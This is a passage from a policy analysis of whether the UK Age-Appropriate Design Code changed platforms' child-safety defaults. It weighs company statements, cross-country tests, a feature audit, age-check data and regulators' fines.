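| Data protection impact assessments | 38% | 48% |
| Design of the user experience | 35% | 52% |

The ICO's evaluation presents the first column as the share of firms that made each change at all. This greatly understates how much firms said they had done and hides that about half credited something other than the code. User experience design, which matters most to a child, was the change in the table that firms were least likely to attribute to the code. When asked what else had prompted them, 56% mentioned news articles and 51% mentioned their own children or those of friends and family. These findings rely on a small group's memory of their own motives.

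The ICO's weakest figures are those on cost. The evaluation's summary of impacts gives an average cost of about £12,500 in early 2021 and £1,000 in late 2022, but those numbers come from the most common cost band in each survey, and an actual average would look very different. Among the 92 firms that reported costs in 2022, 17% had spent more than £100,000, up from 5% the previous autumn, and all of them were medium or large businesses. The share of firms reporting any cost did fall, from 41% of those aware of the code in early 2021 to 29% in late 2022. Only 6% of sole traders had paid anything, compared with 45% of medium-sized firms.

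Some of the time companies spent on the code went unrecorded. One of the three staff at a quiz company learned of the code only because a school asked about the company's privacy policy. She spent extra hours over a couple of weeks reading the rules and talking to schools, reviewed the website and how it stored data, and concluded that nothing needed to change.

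## How much of the 2021 change the UK code caused

The UK code probably caused a large part of the jump in default protections in 2021, but nobody can put a reliable figure on its share. The new settings matched the code and arrived as the ICO was about to apply it, and Google, TikTok and Snap told legislators they had acted on it. But other pressures on these companies were also growing, and many of the new settings reached many countries at once, so it is hard to know what the companies would have done without the code. Researchers have better evidence on two other privacy rules, an American settlement with YouTube and the GDPR, and that evidence helps explain when a binding rule changes a product.

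### What the timing can establish

A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier rate of change to guess what would have happened without the rule. Wood's list averages three default protections a year from 2017 to 2020 and has 25 in 2021, though the yearly counts before 2021 were uneven.

| Year | Default protections announced | Legal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | UK government publishes early proposals on internet safety |
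| 2018 | 0 | GDPR takes effect |
| 2019 | 8 | ICO publishes its draft code; US regulator settles with YouTube |
| 2020 | 4 | UK code comes into force, with a year to prepare; European Commission proposes the Digital Services Act |
| 2021 | 25 | ICO begins to apply the code in September |
| 2022 | 9 | EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| 2023 | 12 | Digital Services Act starts to bind the largest platforms; UK passes the Online Safety Act |

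The size of the 2021 jump depends on which other years count as normal. Without the two TikTok measures that Wood counted twice, 2021 had 23 defaults. That is 20 more than the average for 2017 to 2020, 15 more than in 2019, the busiest earlier year, and 12 or 13 more than the average for 2022 and 2023. So between just over half and nearly nine-tenths of the year's defaults need a special explanation. The comparison with later years may understate the code's effect, because the code was still in force then and may have caused some of those changes too.

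The timing within 2021 is also consistent with the code having caused the changes. Up to 18 of the 25 defaults came in the summer or early autumn, around when the ICO began to apply the code. TikTok's seven January defaults also fit, since they fell within the code's transition year.

However, the peak of 25 defaults reflects a handful of decisions at three companies, so the defaults are not 25 separate pieces of evidence. TikTok's January post and Google's August announcements account for seven each. If one of the three companies acted for a reason other than the code, the number of defaults attributable to the code would be much lower.

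A deadline can also bring forward a change that a company was already planning. If Instagram would have made new teenage accounts private in 2023 anyway, the code gave teenagers two extra years of private accounts, a smaller benefit than the count suggests. The fall from 25 defaults to nine in 2022 fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the companies had finished complying.

Harmful content offers a rough comparison because the code barely covers it. In Wood's list, the four companies announced three changes on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from 2017 to 2020 and four in 2021 alone, including a way to report eating disorder posts on Instagram and wider use of warnings on TikTok searches. The yearly rate rose about fivefold, compared with nearly eightfold for defaults. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but they suggest that something besides the code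 was pushing companies to do more for children in 2021.

### What the companies said about the code

The most direct evidence comes from the companies' statements to legislators, which Wood collected. Theo Bertram of TikTok told a House of Commons committee in September 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations". Four months later, TikTok made under-16s' accounts private. In written evidence to Parliament in September 2021, Google said it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with the ICO Age-Appropriate Design Code".

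In October 2021, Michael Beckerman of TikTok told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had "voluntarily implemented much of" the UK code in the United States. Jennifer Stout of Snap told the subcommittee that her company had complied with the code and was looking at applying it in other markets.

Bertram's statement is the most useful because he made it before the changes, so he could not have been explaining them after the fact. The companies made the other statements when they had a reason to praise the code. They were asking Parliament to bring the Online Safety Bill closer to it, especially on age assurance, and a company can argue against a stricter law more easily if it is seen to obey the existing one. Wood notes that the platforms had raised concerns about the code in 2019, and that all four belong to NetChoice, the trade association that sued to block California's version.

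The companies' statements also don't match their announcements well. Snap told senators that it had complied, but Wood found only one Snap change in 2021, a channel of safety information. Meta announced 16 changes that year, more than any of the others, but Wood quotes no Meta statement crediting the code with any of them.

Wood found only five references to legislation in the announcements of all 128 changes, and none was to the UK code. Four were to the Digital Services Act and one was to the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, an EU law on broadcasting and video platforms.

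The companies' silence about the code is only slight evidence that it didn't cause the changes. Companies like to present safety measures as their own idea, and Wood suggests that they see little reason to advertise the benefits of regulation when that might encourage more of it. Many of the 2021 announcements also went to users in countries where the code had no force. But the references to the Digital Services Act show that companies do sometimes name a law, so their silence about the code still counts for something.

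### Other pressures on the same companies

Some of the rival explanations do not fit the timing or scope of the 2021 changes. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2019 settlement with YouTube over children's data clearly explains some of Wood's earlier entries, such as the 2020 requirement that creators label videos made for children. But the American law behind the settlement protects only children under 13, so it did not require YouTube to make uploads private for users aged 13 to 17, or TikTok to close the accounts of 14-year-olds.

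Congressional pressure is harder to date. The October 2021 hearing came too late to cause the summer's changes, but company executives had already testified before Congress several times and members were threatening new laws.

The EU was still negotiating the Digital Services Act in 2021, so companies may have been anticipating it. Their advertising changes suggest that the Act mattered more later. Meta's 2021 limits were partial, and all four companies had announced further restrictions by 2023, as the Act's ban on profiling-based advertising to children approached.

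Pressure from Ireland's data protection regulator is a stronger alternative explanation, because that regulator supervises many of the largest platforms for the whole EU. In 2021 it published guidance on children's data that had much in common with the UK code, and it later fined TikTok over settings that included public accounts by default. A platform could have made a single change to satisfy both regulators. That change would still be a response to regulation, but the UK code would be only part of the cause.

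Bad publicity and imitation are the hardest other explanations to rule out. Many of the smaller firms in the ICO's survey mentioned news articles as a prompt. After TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private, Instagram had a reason to do the same, whatever the code required. If the code caused TikTok's change and Instagram copied it, the code caused both, but an observer could not tell this from the announcements.

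### Why a comparison across countries is hard

The usual way to separate a law's effect from that of general pressures is to compare a country that has the law with one that does not. If researchers had recorded Instagram's settings for a new 15-year-old user in the UK and Canada in 2019 and again in 2022, they could subtract the Canadian change from the British one. The difference would be the effect of the code, provided that the settings would otherwise have changed in the same way in both countries.

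Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s everywhere. Subtracting the change in other countries from the change in the UK would therefore give zero, whether the code caused the change worldwide or had no effect. Beckerman's testimony suggests a worldwide effect, at least for TikTok, since he said the company had taken much of the code to the United States.

Sixteen- and 17-year-olds offer a better comparison, because the companies treated them differently from country to country. For *Global platforms, partial protections* (2022), Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, worked with local organisations in 14 countries. Their researchers opened accounts as 17-year-olds and recorded the default settings.

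| Country | Instagram app | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany and Slovenia | Private | User chooses "private" or "skip"; skipping makes the account public |
| Finland | User chooses public or private | User chooses "private" or "skip"; skipping makes the account public |
| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Ethiopia, Ghana, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States | User chooses public or private | Public |

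Fairplay concluded that UK and emerging EU rules led to the private defaults, and that companies tended not to extend such protections to places where the law did not require them. The results support a general link between law and design, but the UK code's own effect is less clear because Instagram also made these accounts private by default in Germany and Slovenia, which had no such code.

The GDPR may help explain Instagram's choice of countries. It lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to the use of their data without a parent. Fairplay lists a local minimum age of 16 in Germany and Slovenia, but a minimum of 13 for Instagram in Finland and the UK. Instagram may therefore have used the stricter default where the age of data consent was 16, and added the UK because of the code. This fits all four European results, but four countries are far too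 few to test it, and Fairplay found the choice of countries unclear.

TikTok's results are weaker evidence that the code caused the change. A 17-year-old in the UK got the same prompt as one in Finland, and could end up with a public account by skipping it. The report that found this came out ten months after the ICO began to apply a standard that calls for high privacy by default for everyone under 18. TikTok appears to have chosen this setting for Europe as a whole rather than for the UK specifically, which suggests that European data protection law as a whole mattered more to this setting than the UK code did.

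Fairplay tested at a single point in time, so its results do not show whether these differences appeared in 2021 or earlier. The group was also campaigning for more codes, and it published the results to urge platforms to offer their best protections everywhere. Fortune (2022) reported that 38 other organisations joined Fairplay in writing to TikTok.

In a stronger study, researchers would have opened accounts for 17- and 18-year-olds in several countries before the ICO published its draft in April 2019, then opened new ones every few months. The code covers only under-18s, so if a setting changed for British 17-year-olds, but not for British 18-year-olds or for 17-year-olds elsewhere, the code would be the most likely cause. It is too late to do this for the UK code, because nobody can now open an account on the 2019 version of Instagram. Researchers could still do it in countries that have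 not yet applied a code.

The free games website Poki, which changed its settings only for UK users, comes closest to passing that test, although the 5Rights Foundation's campaign also contributed to the change.

### What the YouTube settlement did to children's content

Researchers have measured the effects of one children's privacy rule much more precisely. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that YouTube had collected data from children without their parents' consent. From January 2020 YouTube stopped personalising anything, including advertising, on videos made for children, and switched off comments, notifications and the option to save them to a playlist. It made these changes worldwide, not only in the United States.

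The change was worldwide, but the new rules applied only to videos made for children, which allowed a comparison within YouTube. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and compares those that had made children's videos before the settlement with those that had not. This should remove the effect of anything that changed for YouTube as a whole.

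The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels produced 18% less content than they would otherwise have, and their views fell by 20%. Their proportion of original content fell by 9% and their use of hand-written captions by 28%. Viewing and production also became more concentrated in the largest channels. In the working paper, the most popular quarter of channels had no significant loss of views, while smaller channels lost more.

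The likely reason is that advertisers pay more for personalised advertising. A few creators had tried turning it off before the change, and their advertisement prices had fallen by 60% to 90%. But Johnson and colleagues could not separate the effect of losing personalised advertising from that of losing recommendations and other features, because YouTube removed them all at once.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap because some creators moved from children's videos to other kinds, so the settlement affected the comparison group as well. Pandemic school closures in 2020 are unlikely to explain the fall, since they would probably have increased children's viewing. Kircher and Foerderer studied 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries and found a similar fall in the supply of children's content.

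The study does not show whether children were better off. YouTube collected less data about them, but they had less to watch, and some may have moved to videos made for adults. Wood counted protections and did not try to count such losses, so his total does not measure what creators or children lost.

The settlement also shows how long a company can put off complying with a specific rule. Since 2013 the FTC's rules had treated the identifiers that track a browser or device as personal information, which largely barred personalised advertising on children's videos without a parent's consent. YouTube made the change more than six years later, after the FTC brought a case against it. Collins, in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, points out that some of YouTube's obligations exceeded the statute, and Johnson and colleagues think that ending all personalisation may have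 done so too.

Even then, the system relied on creators to label their videos correctly, with software as a backup. Mondaq reports that Disney later agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC accused it of failing to label some of its children's videos.

### The GDPR and trackers in apps

Many people expected the GDPR to reduce tracking in apps when it took effect in May 2018. It required companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, set a higher standard for consent, and allowed large fines. To see whether tracking fell, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, searched the code of nearly two million Android apps from the UK app store for trackers, comparing apps from before and after the law. Trackers are pieces of software that send data about the user to another company, often for advertising.

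The researchers found limited change. Trackers were about as widespread as before, and a few large companies still received most of the data. The researchers said their method could not establish what the GDPR had caused because there was no comparison group. Tracking might have grown without the law, in which case a flat result would hide a real effect. The method can also count a tracker that an app contains but never runs. Still, if the law had worked as its supporters hoped, it should have had some visible effect in a sample of this size.

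Kollnig and colleagues suggest several reasons why it did not. One is that the GDPR is technology-neutral. It sets out principles and leaves each company to work out what they require of its software. Small developers often lack the lawyers to do this. They also tend to add trackers as ready-made packages from large advertising companies, which they can't inspect or change. Regulators had small budgets, and the law placed no direct duties on the people who write software.

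The UK code takes its legal force from the GDPR, which already required data protection by default in 2018, with possible fines as large as they were in 2021. Yet most of the platforms' private defaults for teenagers came only after the ICO had spelled out what that requirement meant for children's settings. This suggests that much of the code's contribution was to make an existing duty specific. A company has much less room to dispute whether a location setting is on than to dispute what "data protection by default" means.

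The EU's 2009 principles named private profiles but left them optional, and they changed this setting very little. A binding but general rule also had little effect on it.

Company size could also explain the difference. The GDPR study covers a huge number of mostly obscure apps, while Wood's count covers four of the best-known companies in the world. Regulators and journalists watch Instagram much more closely than a small puzzle game. If that scrutiny explains the difference, a specific code would not change small apps much either.

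Research on children's apps gives some support to this view. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found that tracking was more widespread in Android apps for children than in Android apps generally, even though American law had restricted it for years. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023), published 18 months after the ICO began to apply the UK code, found that a large gap remained between the rules for children's apps and what developers did. Neither study measured the effect of the code, but their findings make it risky to assume that the changes at the four giants spread to the thousands of smaller services the code also covers.

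### The interests of the people who measured it

Most of the evidence for the code's effect comes from people who had a stake in it. Wood oversaw the writing and introduction of the code at the ICO. Baroness Kidron co-wrote the foreword to his report, and her 5Rights Foundation funds the research centre behind it. The ICO evaluated its own policy, and Fairplay was a campaign group.

The evidence can be true despite these interests. Wood published the figure of five references to legislation, which fits his conclusion less well than any other number, and two outside academics reviewed his report. The people who know the subject best have often worked on it, and companies gave independent researchers little information. But none of these evaluators had much reason to look hard for other causes, and anyone using their work should check the claims against the underlying list.

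The claims have also become stronger with repetition. In 2024 Wood wrote that he could not link some of the changes to a single law with absolute certainty, but that it was "reasonable to conclude" that legislation and regulation were driving significant numbers of them. When his second study came out in May 2026, the 5Rights Foundation's summary, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), said that regulation, especially the UK code, had driven "a number of significant design changes". The university's press release, LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), said the first study had found that legislation and regulation drove all 128 changes. Three of those 128 are Instagram features from 2017, such as letting users choose who could comment on their posts, that were in place before Parliament passed the law requiring a code.

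## Whether the protections lasted and work when tested

Researchers who opened teenage accounts on Instagram in 2026 still got private ones, so at least one of the main defaults of 2021 has lasted. Since 2024, however, the largest companies have shifted towards optional tools, announcing more of them than defaults, and very few families use such tools. When auditors tested 86 advertised safety features, 51 failed. It is still unknown whether the UK code has reduced harm to children.

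### From defaults to tools

Wood's second study covers 108 changes made between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including games, video services and AI chatbots. As before, he wrote to the companies and searched their press releases, blogs and policy updates. Five platforms replied, and several large ones said they lacked the resources, according to the 5Rights Foundation.

The total of 108 covers many more companies over a much shorter period than the 128 in his first study, so the two totals are not comparable. But both studies cover Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Default protections were the largest category for these four before 2024, with 63 of the 128 changes. Comparing the two studies in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) points out that the largest category from 2024 to 2026 was end-user tools, most prominently parental controls.

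On the other platforms, defaults remained the most common kind of change. Part of this contrast arises because Wood counts age assurance as a default protection, and it makes up much of what the other platforms did. An age check is on from the start, but whether it protects a child depends on what the platform does with the result. Many of these platforms named the Online Safety Act as their reason for introducing checks. This is better evidence of cause than Wood had in his first study, where the announcements rarely mentioned any law, but we can infer little from it about the UK Children's Code.

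There are two main explanations for the turn to optional tools at the four largest companies. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* treats it as a retreat and blames weak enforcement. It argues that these tools shift responsibility to families and leave unchanged the default practices that are riskiest for children and most profitable for companies. Posos Devrani suggests that the companies had already built their main defaults and now put their visible effort into changes that are easier to announce and harder to verify.

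A count of new announcements can't settle this. A company that made teenage accounts private in 2021 can't announce the same change again in 2025, though the default still protects each new user. The number of new defaults would therefore probably have fallen even at a company that was doing its best. The behaviour of other platforms also fits this explanation better. They face the same laws and regulators, so if weak enforcement were enough to push companies towards tools, they should have moved the same way. Many instead added defaults that other companies already had. Pinterest, for instance, made accounts private by default two years after TikTok and Instagram.

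But the four companies still had defaults left to add. In early 2024 all four still personalised children's feeds by default, despite the UK code's standard on profiling. Meta later added some defaults, such as those in Instagram's Teen Accounts. The most plausible account combines the two explanations, that the companies had finished the easier defaults and that they avoided the ones that would limit how the feed holds a child's attention.

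Posos Devrani also blames section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its safety duty. She argues that this makes the codes a ceiling. The section may well discourage companies from doing more than Ofcom lists, but it also applies to the platforms that kept adding defaults.

### Why optional tools protect few children

A parental control protects a child only if a parent knows it exists, finds it, links an account to the child's, picks sensible settings and leaves them on. Some families drop out at every step. If, for example, half of parents know about a tool, half of those set it up and half of those keep using it, the tool covers one child in eight, even if it works perfectly.

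Actual take-up is far lower on some platforms. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in March, reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and on Discord, a chat service, have a parent using the monitoring tools. The companies supplied those figures. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenage accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

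Parents use controls built into devices more than they use platforms' own tools. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 47% of American parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones and 35% said they used controls on game consoles. The real gap is probably smaller, because parents may overstate their use, while the platform figures come from account records. A gap still makes sense, since a parent sets up a phone once, whereas the average teenager uses about 40 apps, each with its own controls. A stranger who meets a child in a game can also continue the conversation on Discord and then on Instagram, and no single platform's tool covers all of it.

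The tools also differ in name and function from one platform to the next. *Empowered or overwhelmed* (2026), by Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families on digital life, finds that this confuses families and can lead them to miss key settings. Parent Zone wants Ofcom to set a common vocabulary and make platforms list all their tools in their risk assessments. Parents with more money and education tend to manage the controls better, so relying on the controls protects children least when their parents have the least time.

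Much of the evidence about minors' take-up of platform protections comes from American lawsuits. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared internal documents from those cases with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok must write under the EU's Digital Services Act. It found that take-up of screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls was often below 2% of minor users. The companies' EU assessments presented such measures as ways of reducing risk, but were largely descriptive. In this case, the lawsuits revealed data that a binding duty to assess risk had not.

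Break reminders show how a company can give an accurate figure that misleads. Instagram introduced Take a Break in 2021 as an optional reminder, and Meta said that about 90% of teenagers who used tools like it kept them on. Android Authority, citing a data scientist's testimony, reports that internal figures later showed that between 0.165% and 0.2% of teenagers made proper use of it. These figures can both be true, because the first leaves out everyone who never turned the reminder on. Instagram has since turned it on by default for teenagers.

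Meta argues in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers quote its documents selectively to build a misleading story. This is a serious objection to claims about Meta's motives, which depend on context, but a weaker one to the take-up rates, since the figures Snap and Discord released are just as low.

### An audit of 86 advertised features

In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, published the audit *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the team began work on it in December 2025 with support from the Heat Initiative, an American nonprofit that campaigns for child safety online.

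The researchers tested 86 safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had advertised, using some accounts with children's birth dates and others for adults aged 25 or older. Clare Duffy of CNN reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that they checked whether a young person using the app normally would come across each feature, whether a teenager could get round it, and whether an adult could get past the limits on messaging children. She writes that a feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically find and use it.

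Thirty-five features passed. Nine never appeared, even when the researchers followed the company's own description of what would trigger them. Another 34 were broken, meaning they failed to do their job or a child could get round them very easily, and 12 of these were also hard to find. The remaining eight failed only because they were too deep in the settings.

| Platform | Features tested | Features that failed | Failure rate |
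|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

The failure counts for Instagram and YouTube are calculated from the published rates. A chart caption in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives 20 and 10 instead, but those would make the total 50, and the audit reports 51.

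Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, notes that the audit does not claim to show which platform is safest. The rates cover only the features each company advertised, so a company that promises few protections has few that can fail. They also count every feature equally, whether it hides a child's account from strangers or asks a commenter to think again. The EU's 2009 marks for social networks had the same weakness.

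The results varied a good deal by type of risk. Every feature meant to prevent bullying failed on all four platforms, and only a third of the features against compulsive use passed. On Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, users could snooze the reminder to take a break. Many filters relied on lists of blocked words, so a misspelling could get past them. After a teenage account on TikTok searched for material on eating disorders and self-harm, the app suggested further searches drawn from communities that promote anorexia.

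On Snapchat, an adult test account could find a child's account and send it messages without restriction. Once the child accepted the friend request, all the earlier messages appeared with no warning. Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with children who did not follow them, but if the child wrote first, the adult could reply freely. Ofcom's *Tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* records that in March 2026 Ofcom told six popular services they were not doing enough in four areas, including contact from strangers.

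### The companies' objections

All four companies defended their features. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and argued that some "missing" features had no reason to appear. The researchers saw no warning screens over sensitive posts, but Meta said there may have been no sensitive posts in their feeds. It also said that its prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment was not designed for users who follow each other, and that a teenager who messages an adult has shown that they want to connect.

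Snap said many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass its protections, which typical users would not make. TikTok said its internal review had confirmed that its features worked. YouTube pointed out that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. That figure excludes parents who had not used the accounts, and the audit did not test parental controls.

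The headline rate depends partly on the researchers' strict definition of success, but the result is still poor under a looser one. If the nine missing features are excluded, assuming Meta is right about them, and the eight features that were only hard to find count as successes, 34 of 77 features (44%) still failed.

Snap's objection could lower the rate further, because the "broken" group includes features that work but are easy to get round. The objection is more persuasive for some features than others. A teenager who spends an hour looking for loopholes may not be typical, but misspelling a word is ordinary behaviour, and a limit on messages from adults has to stop adults who try to get past it.

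### What the audit suggests about defaults and laws

Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led the audit, said the main lesson was that making the safest experience the default works very well. Instagram's private accounts for teenagers passed. So did TikTok for Younger Users, a version for under-13s in which children can watch videos but cannot search or send messages. A child who gives an age under 13 goes straight into it and cannot then enter an older birth date on that device. Seven of the networks in the EU's 2009 tests had no such safeguard.

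The test favours protections that are on by default, because children don't have to find them in the settings. But several of the search blocks and messaging limits failed even though they needed no action from the child.

The audit largely tests voluntary promises. Both universities are American, no federal law required platforms to offer teenagers most of these features, and litigation had kept most of California's design code from taking effect. Companies may do better where a regulator can require protections. In 2024, NTIA's *Recommended practices for industry*, from a US government task force, noted that some services offered protections in the UK and Australia that they did not offer American children. Running the same 86 tests on British teenage accounts would show how much difference the law makes.

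Under-13s are the exception, because American law does protect their data. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that TikTok for Younger Users dates from 2019, the year the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company that became TikTok for breaking that law. A binding rule therefore backs one of the audit's clearest successes, and Instagram's private accounts match a standard in the UK code, but two examples are at most suggestive evidence that binding rules made the difference.

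Ma and colleagues analysed 352 press releases and safety pages that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024, but did not test any features. They sorted the companies' claims into seven problem areas. Most of the material was about harmful content and messages between users. The companies wrote much less about who can access children's data, which is the main subject of the UK code.

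The study also found that companies repeatedly described features that did not match what was available to users, explained unclearly or inconsistently how features worked, and gave little evidence that the features reduced any risk. Wood's and Mootz and Blocker's lists of announced changes also rely on companies' descriptions, so some of the changes they logged probably reached users late, as Instagram's private default did in web browsers, or not at all.

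### How many children get round age checks

Most of these protections depend on age assurance. Wood found at least one method on 46 of the 70 platforms in his second study, and 12 methods overall. The most common was facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a photo or video, followed by matching a face to an identity document and checking a credit card. Eleven platforms relied only on the age users typed in, which LSE notes is not an effective method. Between half and two-thirds of the platforms did more than ask users their age, depending on whether the 46 include those 11.

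Age checks have become stricter since July 2025, when Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect under the Online Safety Act. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports Ofcom's finding that, among children whom a service asked to verify their age, the share who met a "highly effective" check, meaning one Ofcom considers reliable, rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. Ofcom also found that 32 sampled services completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, about 23 times as many as in the previous six months. This total shows that the services acted, but it includes adults proving their age, so it does not show how many children the checks kept out.

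Surveys differ on how many children evade age checks. Internet Matters, a British nonprofit that advises parents, surveyed families after the codes took effect. Almost half of the children thought the checks were easy to bypass and around a third said they had done so, Posos Devrani reports. More than a quarter of parents said they had let their child get round a check. But Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* concludes that circumvention "appears low", while warning that some children may not admit to it. Ofcom also found that checks on pornography sites seemed to deter many of the children who tried to get in.

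The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. "Age check" can mean anything from typing a birth year to scanning a face, and in July 2025 three-quarters of the children whom services asked for their age faced a check that was less than highly effective. Many of the children who told Internet Matters that they had bypassed a check may have just typed a false date. If so, the survey mostly shows that self-declared age is unreliable, and evasion should fall as stricter checks spread. Parents who help their children get past checks are a harder problem, because an adult can pass almost any check for a child.

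RPC's *Online Safety* explains that Ofcom did not aim to reach a final verdict on whether the checks work, and did not assess how well they enforce a minimum age. The lack of a minimum-age assessment will soon matter more because the UK government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s from some social media platforms from spring 2027, according to Internet Matters' *Social media age restrictions for families*.

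### Whether children come to less harm

Posos Devrani concludes that regulation can clearly move platforms, but that nobody yet knows whether this makes children safer. The 5Rights Foundation goes further, saying the evidence in Wood's second study indicates that children's safety has not yet significantly improved. It cites persistent risks and design changes that have not kept up with the evidence of danger or the growth of AI. Persistent risks are a reason for concern, but they cannot show that the UK code had no effect, because they might have been worse without it.

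The companies publish little that would show whether the protections work. In its reply to the audit, Meta said that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. These are the right things to measure, but Meta was describing its own product. There is also little independent research on parental controls. The California paper cites a literature review that found only one study comparing children's experiences online before and after their families used the controls.

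It is also difficult to decide which harm to look for. A report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) separates severe harms to individual children, such as exploitation, from the average effect of technology on all children. Much of the UK code concerns severe harms to individuals. Hiding a child's location from strangers may prevent a few terrible crimes a year without changing the average wellbeing of teenagers. A national mental health survey could therefore miss the code's main benefit, and any improvement in the survey results could have many other causes.

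A better test would compare similar children who did and did not get a protection. Because Instagram's 2021 default covered only new accounts, researchers could compare 15-year-olds who joined just before the change with those who joined just after, and count the messages each group received from unknown adults. Only Instagram has the records needed for this. Posos Devrani proposes a legal right of access to such data that would build on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which already gives researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms.

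## Enforcement by British and Irish regulators

The ICO has fined three companies over children's data since Parliament ordered the UK code, for a total of £27.4 million. All three cases concerned children under 13 whose ages the company had not properly checked, and none concerned default settings, which are the centre of the code. Ireland's regulator, working without a statutory code, has fined two companies over default settings. Each of those fines was more than 20 times the largest British one. Every penalty in both countries came after the big changes platforms made in 2021.

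### The fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles the European cases against Instagram and TikTok because both companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

| Company and regulator | Date of fine | Conduct | Law breached | Penalty | Appeal | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Ireland | September 2022 | Made children's accounts public by default and displayed contact details of children with business accounts | GDPR, including data protection by default | €405 million | Meta went to court | Had already made new younger teenagers' accounts private in July 2021 |
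| TikTok, UK | April 2023 | Used data about under-13s without parental consent, May 2018 to July 2020 | GDPR rules on consent, fairness and transparency | £12.7 million | Lost in August 2026, gave up in September | Says its safeguards have changed since 2020 |
| TikTok, Ireland | September 2023 | Made teenagers' accounts public by default, July to December 2020 | GDPR, including data protection by default | €345 million | TikTok went to court | Had made under-16s' accounts private in January 2021; then preselected "private" for new users aged 16 and 17 |
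| MediaLab (Imgur), UK | February 2026 | No age checks, parental consent or impact assessment, September 2021 to September 2025 | UK GDPR, Articles 5(1)(a), 6, 8 and 35 | £247,590 | None; accepted the provisional findings | Blocked UK users |
| Reddit, UK | February 2026 | No age checks until July 2025 and no impact assessment for children until January 2025 | UK GDPR, Articles 5(1)(a), 6, 8 and 35 | £14,472,500 | Appealed in April 2026, withdrew in December | Age checks for mature content; asks new users their age |

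The ICO had proposed fining TikTok £27 million in September 2022. After hearing the company's arguments, it dropped a provisional finding about sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, and cut the fine to £12.7 million. Reports differ on how many children the case involved. The ICO's 2023 announcement put the number of under-13s using TikTok in 2020 at up to 1.4 million, while The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) gives 1.75 million.

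### What the British fines rest on

All three British fines rest on data protection law, and the central argument is much the same in each. A company needs a lawful basis for using anyone's personal data. If it relies on consent, a parent must consent for a child under 13. A company that doesn't check ages can't tell which of its users need a parent's consent, so it uses some children's data with no lawful basis.

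The company's own rules about young children made little difference. Imgur, an image-sharing site, accepted under-13s if a parent supervised them, but the ICO's *MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) reports that its owner had no way of knowing which users those were. Reddit's terms banned under-13s, but the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) reports that a large number were on the platform anyway and that Reddit had no measures to check ages until July 2025.

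The ICO used the code as a standard for judging conduct. Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* explains that the ICO cited the code, the UK GDPR and official guidance together as reasons why Reddit should have assessed the risks to children. Reddit allowed users aged 13 to 17 throughout, so it could hardly argue that the code did not apply. But the ICO could probably have fined both companies without the code, because it had already fined TikTok on similar grounds for conduct that ended before the code came into force.

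The code lets a company apply its standards to everyone instead of checking ages, but the ICO does not give that choice to a company that sets a minimum age. If a service bars children under 13, the ICO expects it to keep them out with robust checks. The ICO told Reddit that asking users to declare their age is too easy to bypass. Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* recommends that other companies read the 200-page Reddit notice to learn more about what the ICO means by "robust".

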